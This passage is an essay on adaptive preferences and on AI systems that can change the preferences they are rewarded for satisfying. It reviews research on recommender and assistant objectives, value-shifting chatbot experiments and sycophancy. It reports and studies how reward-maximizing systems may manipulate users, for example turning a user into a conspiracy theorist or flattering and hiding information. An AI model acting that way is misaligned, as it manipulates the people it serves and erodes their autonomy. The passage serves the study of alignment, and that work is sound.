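Some philosophers build a standard into autonomy itself, so that a preference for something terrible can't be fully autonomous. But a political prisoner on hunger strike wants to go without food, as the starving woman does, and the prisoner's choice may be the freest she has left. Enoch looks instead at what caused the preference. He argues that adaptive preferences shaped by injustice lack "nonalienation", the kind of autonomy in which a person's life follows their own deep commitments. Such preferences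 may still have "sovereignty", which means that the person has the last word. Anyone who holds this view needs a way to distinguish the starving woman from the former slaves who campaigned for abolition, because injustice helped to shape their convictions too. One difference is that the former slaves' convictions opposed the injustice, while the woman's preference accommodates it.

### A drug for an unjust job

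Imagine Marta cleans offices for a firm that pays women 20% less than men for the same work. She has complained, and no other job is available to her. The unfairness makes her angry every evening. She hears of a daily pill that would stop her minding, thinks about it for a month, and starts taking it. Soon she says the pay is fine.

| Test | Is the change acceptable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Yes | She chose the pill knowing what it would do |
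| Approval afterwards | Yes | She is content, although the pill made her so |
| Elster's contrast | Yes | She changed herself deliberately |
| Christman's conditions | Probably | She thought about the change and didn't resist it |
| Full information | It depends | Her anger might or might not have led to fair pay |
| Extrapolated volition | Unclear | Different ways of reflecting might favour peace of mind or self-respect |
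| Independent standards | Partly | Relief from distress is good, but thinking unfair pay is fine is not |
| Enoch's thesis | Not fully her own, if she has adapted | Injustice shaped her new preference |

Much depends on what the pill changes. It might remove only her anger, so that she would still think the pay unfair and would move to a fair employer at once. Like the colostomy patients, she would then be content without having adapted her preferences. A stronger pill might make her prefer this job to the same job with fair pay. If a fair employer opened next door, she would turn it down, and the pill would then cost her a fifth of a man's wage.

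The full-information test is awkward to apply here because its answer depends on facts that Marta can't know. If six more months of complaints would make the firm give in, her fully informed adviser would tell her to stay angry. If nothing would work, the adviser might tell her to take the pill. Marta has to decide by guessing whether the firm would give in.

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate Marta's choice from her employer's conduct. It can be reasonable for her to take the pill and still wrong for the firm to benefit from it. Enoch warns that taking away someone's best option, without changing the conditions that make it the best, adds insult to injury. Banning the pill without changing her pay would do that. But the firm can't cite her contentment as evidence that the pay is fair, because the pill produced it.

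If all 30 women at the firm take the pill, each may correctly judge that her own anger would make no difference, and each may pass every test of approval. But then nobody is left to complain, so the pay stays as it is for them and for the women the firm hires next.

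## AI systems that serve preferences they also influence

Marta's employer could stop the complaints about pay by raising it or by getting the cleaners to take the pill. An AI system built to satisfy people's preferences can likewise change the world to match those preferences or change the preferences themselves. If it is scored only on how satisfied people end up, the score gives it no reason to favour changing the world, and changing the preferences may be easier.

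In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a woman, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her first request is like installing an app to limit time on social media, but the assistant can also affect how much she cares about eating well. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, and she thinks the assistant has served her well.

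*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) asks whether AI systems should cater to people's immediate preferences or challenge them for their long-term benefit. A good friend faces the same question but, unlike these systems, hasn't been trained with rewards for whatever satisfies people most.

### Preferences that the system can move

Developers often train an AI system to maximise a reward, a number that represents how much a person likes what the system does. The standard mathematics treats the reward function, the rule that assigns these numbers, as fixed, but Carroll and colleagues let it change. In their model, each moment consists of a state of the world and a state of the person's mind, and the system's actions can alter both. The person's mental state includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and it determines how they rate what happens.

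In their simplest example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown another at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his old self. Suppose that doing nothing counts as 0 whichever Bob is judging. If the system shows him conspiracy theories twice, its total score depends on which of his preferences do the scoring:

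- By his initial preferences, it is −100 − 100 = −200.
- By the preferences he has at each moment, it is −100 + 100 = 0.
- By his final preferences, it is 100 + 100 = 200.

The disagreement grows with the number of showings.

| Times the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory | Initial preferences | Preferences at each moment | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | 200 |
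| 3 | −300 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | −1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

A system scored by Bob's preferences at each moment would leave him alone if it planned only one step ahead, but would convert him if it planned three or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for permanent changes. If a person would on average be more satisfied after a change than the system could ever make them without it, a system that adds up their satisfaction moment by moment will bring the change about, as long as it plans far enough ahead. Such a system would give the novelist her gardening pill. It has to plan ahead because a change may lower satisfaction at first. A change that lowers it by 300 points once and then adds one point a day makes up the loss in 300 days.

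Limiting how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence, because some of it is rewarded immediately. Misleading headlines, for example, get clicks today but make readers lose trust in the site. A system that optimizes only for the next click will use them, while planning further ahead gives it a reason to avoid them. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer planning.

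They also point out that one can retell Bob's story with the same scores so that the influence seems welcome. Suppose a coaching app persuades a man to go running. He hates the first run but then loves running for as long as the app keeps encouraging him. Whether the influence is legitimate must therefore depend on something the scores leave out, such as how the system changed the person or whether the new preference is a good one.

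### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that developers could give a system when preferences change, and found a serious weakness in each.

| Objective | What scores the outcome | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's preferences at each moment | It rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Their preferences at the end | It rewards any influence that leaves them approving |
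| Myopic | Their present preferences, with no thought for later | It allows quick tricks and makes the system less capable |
| Initial | Their preferences at the start | It can lock those preferences in |
| Privileged | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Natural shifts | The preferences they would have had without the system | It gives up on helping them develop better ones |
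| Constrained real-time | Their preferences at each moment, but the system may not alter how these develop | It may leave the system little to do |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set of preferences they could come to have | Often only inaction passes |

The objectives that use current or later preferences matter most in practice, because common training methods resemble them. Many recommender systems, which choose what people see next, learn to maximise clicks over time, and each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot developers commonly have people compare finished answers, then train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Carroll and colleagues liken this to scoring by final preferences, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. This training can reward a model for flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

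Scoring a system by people's initial preferences looks safer, since the system gains nothing by making them easier to please. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted, it would keep him one, and make him one again if he recovered. Such a system can also make people miserable by changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that served this ambition would encourage him until he became a poet, and keep encouraging him after he came to hate it, because it would still be scored by his old preferences.

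Natural shifts can fail Derek in the same way, since he would have kept wanting to be a poet without the system. Humanity's extrapolated volition could be a privileged set of preferences, but a system might still lead people away from those preferences while satisfying them.

The last and most cautious objective allows the system to act only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case it allows only inaction, because the original Bob objects to any influence. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction is allowed, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That seems right for a machine that spreads conspiracy theories. But giving up the system would be a loss in education or therapy, where people often want help because they hope to change, even though one possible version of them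 may object.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definitive best objective exists. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose preferences are changing even though they have no theory of how to do it. They use deliberately simple examples and assume that the system knows what people prefer and how those preferences will change. Research from 2025 and 2026 has tested how steady people's answers are and how much AI systems influence them, and has proposed new limits on that influence.

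### Noise or a change of mind

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to make the same moral choices repeatedly. Participants completed up to five sessions over about two weeks. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, in varying order and layout so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

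When shown the same pair of patients repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were more evenly balanced.

This measure doesn't distinguish noise from a change of mind. Someone who chose patient A five times and then patient B five times gets the same score as someone who alternated between them. But an AI system that learns from their answers should treat them differently. Suppose a woman favours A but picks B by mistake 20% of the time. A system that follows her latest answer will be wrong 20% of the time, while one that follows the majority of nine answers will be wrong only about 2% of the time, if her mistakes are independent. But if she changes her mind after the sixth of nine answers,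 the system that follows the majority will act on the view she has abandoned, while the one that follows her latest answer will act on her current view.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the trend was weak. The 153 participants whose answers and models were both relatively unstable were the hardest to predict. AI models trained on one person's answers had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the 147 participants who were stable on both measures. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together.

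Some of that extra error is unavoidable, because no model can predict a random slip. But for the least stable group, the error also grew with time since training in three of four tests. A constant rate of slips would not cause this increase, so some of these people were probably changing how they decided or becoming more careless.

Even a steady trend can be hard to interpret. The most consistent participants relied more on the feature that mattered most to them as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues consider that these participants may have been getting tired, in which case a system should rely on their earlier answers, or that practice may have clarified their views, in which case it should rely on the later ones. They recommend also asking people for their reasons, because choices alone can't show which explanation is right. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical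 decisions, and doctors who allocate real kidneys might have more stable preferences.

### How much AI assistants move people's values

A person's answers may also change because the system that learns from those answers has influenced the person. In an experiment reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults wrote advice about three strangers' dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live.

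Of the 200 participants, 150 talked through the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers had told the models not to recommend anything or promote any value.

After each dilemma, participants answered a questionnaire about Schwartz's values. On a scale from 1 to 6, those who had chatted moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal values, relative to social ones, than those who had only read. That is 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, more than any value in the Dutch panel moved on average in 11 years. Most of the change was in self-enhancement, the values of achievement and power. How much people liked or trusted the assistant didn't predict how far they moved.

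The difference had almost disappeared after the third dilemma, which people worked through without AI a few minutes later. About a third of the narrowing came from a rise in the readers' scores, so the people who had chatted may not have fully returned to where they began. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, and the extra thinking time may have contributed to the shift. The result looks more like a temporary change in which values people had in mind than a change in the values themselves.

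Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found a longer-lasting effect when a chatbot was trying to persuade. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts they had rated above 5 and for strictness about those below 5. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where it argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 where it argued for leniency. Two weeks later, the averages were 4.7 and 6.8 respectively. Ratings of acts that people hadn't discussed in moral terms barely changed.

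Teng and colleagues say the effect strengthened over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken straight after the chat. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer again, which could explain some of the shift. The comparison acts can't rule this out by themselves, because they included both high and low ratings, whose movements would cancel out, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did. Even so, someone who judges one manager more leniently doesn't necessarily care less about fairness than before.

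Persuasion of this kind can also be welcome. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. This is the opposite of what happened to Bob, and a rule against all influence would forbid such conversations.

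Other experiments concern sycophantic AI, which readily affirms whatever users think. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict. It was also less likely than other AI to mention the other person's point of view. Yet people trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again, so a company that trained its models on users' ratings would have a reason to make them sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with such a system came to expect that it would take more effort to feel understood by those closest to them. When offered different versions, most people chose the sycophantic one because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood.

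Researchers can also look for influence in a system's replies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with AI, uses the category "value judgment distortion" for cases such as a system confidently telling users what they should value instead of helping them work it out. This method can flag a risky reply without surveying users before and after the conversation, but it can't show whether their values changed.

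None of these experiments followed people's values through months of daily use. An effect that fades within minutes could still matter to someone who consults an assistant before every decision. No one knows whether such effects build up or people get used to them.

### Values at a fixed date, or values as they change

Instead of tracking people's values as they change, developers could record them at a fixed date. Roger Dearnaley considers using human values from just before AI surpasses human intelligence. There would be plenty of evidence about those values, but people's views on later technologies would be naive because they would have had little experience of them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that AI changes what the words for values mean in practice. For example, people now have to decide whether honesty requires disclosing that a machine wrote a letter.

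Tomašev and colleagues modelled what happens when an assistant keeps serving an outdated picture of its user. People's values in the model shift at random, move towards those of their neighbours, and adapt to changing circumstances. The assistant pulls them back towards its picture of what they used to value. If one ignores neighbours and chance, and circumstances change at a steady speed, the equations imply that people end up trailing behind by a fixed distance:

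distance behind = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Here v is how far circumstances move each month, w is the share of the gap that people close each month by learning, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of their values. If v is 1 and w is 0.1, people without an assistant trail circumstances by 10 units. With an assistant whose pull is 0.2, they trail by 14 units if it closes half the gap between its picture and their actual values each month, and by 110 if it closes only 2%. If it never updates its picture, they keep falling further behind.

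Tomašev and colleagues conclude that an adaptive assistant may be preferable to a fixed one. But their assistant can only hold people back, whereas the assistants in Rahman and colleagues' experiment seem to have pushed people, for a few minutes, towards values they hadn't held before. Values also count as successful in the model when they suit current conditions, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting those conditions can be morally necessary.

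An assistant that follows people's values as they change avoids this lag, but it can also change those values itself and then follow them. Preserving the assistant's goal doesn't prevent this. Dearnaley compares a system that serves whatever people currently want to someone whose goal is to wear the latest fashion, and who replaces their wardrobe every year without changing that goal. The system could likewise change what people want while its own goal stayed the same, and it would best achieve that goal if people wanted something simple and easy to supply.

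### Subtracting the system's influence

A system might instead serve the values people would have had without it. Dearnaley compares a system guided by values it influences to a vehicle that steers by a magnetic compass but has a strong magnetic field of its own. However, it is hard to work out what people would value without the system's influence. A society that had banned AI would probably be more cautious than ours in other ways too, so its values would differ from ours for reasons besides the absence of AI. Even chess programs, which nobody designed to change anyone's values, have altered how people play chess and think about it.

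Some influence is easier to exclude. Dearnaley proposes that a system ignore changes in people's preferences that it or anyone else caused by damaging them, such as by addicting, terrifying or lying to them. This would rule out much of the worst manipulation, but it would still allow Alice's assistant to soothe her with true and comforting remarks, and allow all the ways ordinary upbringing and culture can change a person's values.

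In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think that preventing all influence is implausible, and propose limiting it. Their system would try to improve people's well-being within certain constraints. One limits how much conflict the system may create between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values. For example, it shouldn't help a man earn more for his family by giving him so much evening work that he never sees them. Another limits how much the person may later regret what happened.

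Like every test based on later approval, the limit on regret fails to protect Bob the conspiracy theorist, because he doesn't regret his beliefs. *Constructive Alignment* therefore also calls for limits on how far a system may shift people's preferences and beliefs. Such a limit would protect Bob, but it needs a measure of distance between sets of preferences, and somebody has to decide how much change to allow. It would have to cover the total change across conversations as well as the change in each one, or the system could change someone's views without limit in small steps.

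### Anchoring values to a starting point

Dearnaley's own proposals limit how far humanity's values can move in total. One is to subtract a penalty from a system's score that grows with the distance between people's values at the time and their values just before superhuman AI:

score = satisfaction of current values − k × distance from the anchor

Suppose a change in values would raise people's satisfaction by 30 points and take them 10 units from the anchor, with a penalty of k points per unit. The system gains by bringing the change about if k is 2, since the penalty is 20, but not if k is 4, since the penalty is then 40. Dearnaley admits he has no good way to choose k, because that would require predicting how societies with superhuman AI would develop.

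He also considers other anchors. An average over everyone who has ever lived would be less biased towards the present, but it would give great weight to people who lived before modern science, and we don't know what many of them valued. An average over recent decades would itself drift. A more elaborate idea is to simulate many slightly different histories and favour values that people in most of them would approve of. But if the simulated societies used the same method, they would converge, and the system would lose the independent opinions it was meant to consult.

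He tentatively prefers a proposal called "evolved-values learning". The AI system would serve people's values as they change, and would use humanity's evolved likes and dislikes, such as a fondness for happy children and gardens, only to break ties. It would ignore nearly all value changes from brain implants. It would count changes from gene editing only if the edited people could survive with Stone Age technology at least as well as a naturally evolved species in some habitat.

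Dearnaley tests this on two imagined edits. If people removed the genes that make some of them psychopaths, the system would still have to consider what psychopaths would have wanted, because those genes could spread again in a Stone Age population. But if people were changed so that they could dehumanise an enemy only after that enemy had dehumanised someone, he thinks groups with this trait could compete successfully with groups without it, so the system would accept their more peaceful values.

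This anchor leaves culture free to change. People have accepted slavery and rejected it with almost the same genes, so the anchor would have allowed abolition but would also allow slavery's return. It is also unclear why success as a hunter-gatherer should decide which values count. The anchor would rule out an implant that made people kinder, but it might allow a gene that made them better at raiding their neighbours.

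The deeper objection to any anchor is that it lasts only if AI systems would keep to it when later generations wanted to remove it, which would give the generation that sets it what Dearnaley calls a "posthumous veto". If the slave owner of 1750 had built such systems, they would still be defending his values. Dearnaley sees no rational way to choose between binding our descendants and letting them drift away from everything we care about. He expects people to split roughly evenly, depending on how much they like or fear novelty.

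Even without the anchor, later generations wouldn't be entirely free, because the AI systems that served them would also influence what they wanted. A compromise would be to build systems whose goals people can correct later, but by then the systems might already have influenced the people correcting them.

### Norms agreed among people

All these proposals try to identify the right preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target. According to Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026), they propose that AI systems should be more like tools built for particular purposes and follow norms that the people affected could agree on. A hospital's system, for instance, would follow medical ethics. Nurses may put more emphasis on speaking up for patients and doctors on accurate diagnosis, but both professions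 accept principles such as respecting patients' autonomy and avoiding harm. Averaging all the staff's preferences could blur the differences between their roles.

Norms have an advantage when a system can influence its users, because they can restrict its methods directly. A rule against changing people's beliefs to keep them watching would protect Bob without anyone having to decide which version of his preferences counts. Another rule could require Alice's assistant to remind her of her earlier request before placing the order, and then do as she says. She could still change her mind, but the assistant would not be allowed to make her forget why she had asked.

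Li also describes work by Edelman and colleagues on "thick" values, which include an account of why they deserve to be norms. A preference for scrolling through videos could come from enjoyment or addiction. If a system also had to represent what is good about watching them, it would have some basis for telling the two apart. Making that distinction requires a view about which reasons are good, so it raises the same disagreements as any other test of whether a change of values is legitimate.

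Agreeing on norms is difficult too. Li cites a study in which people from historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from its developers' rules. Communities with the time and institutions to deliberate would probably have more influence than those without. Norms also need revising as circumstances change, and people may use an assistant to help revise them. In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations when they wrote their advice. A panel that discussed an assistant's rules with that assistant might similarly carry the assistant's emphasis into the rules.
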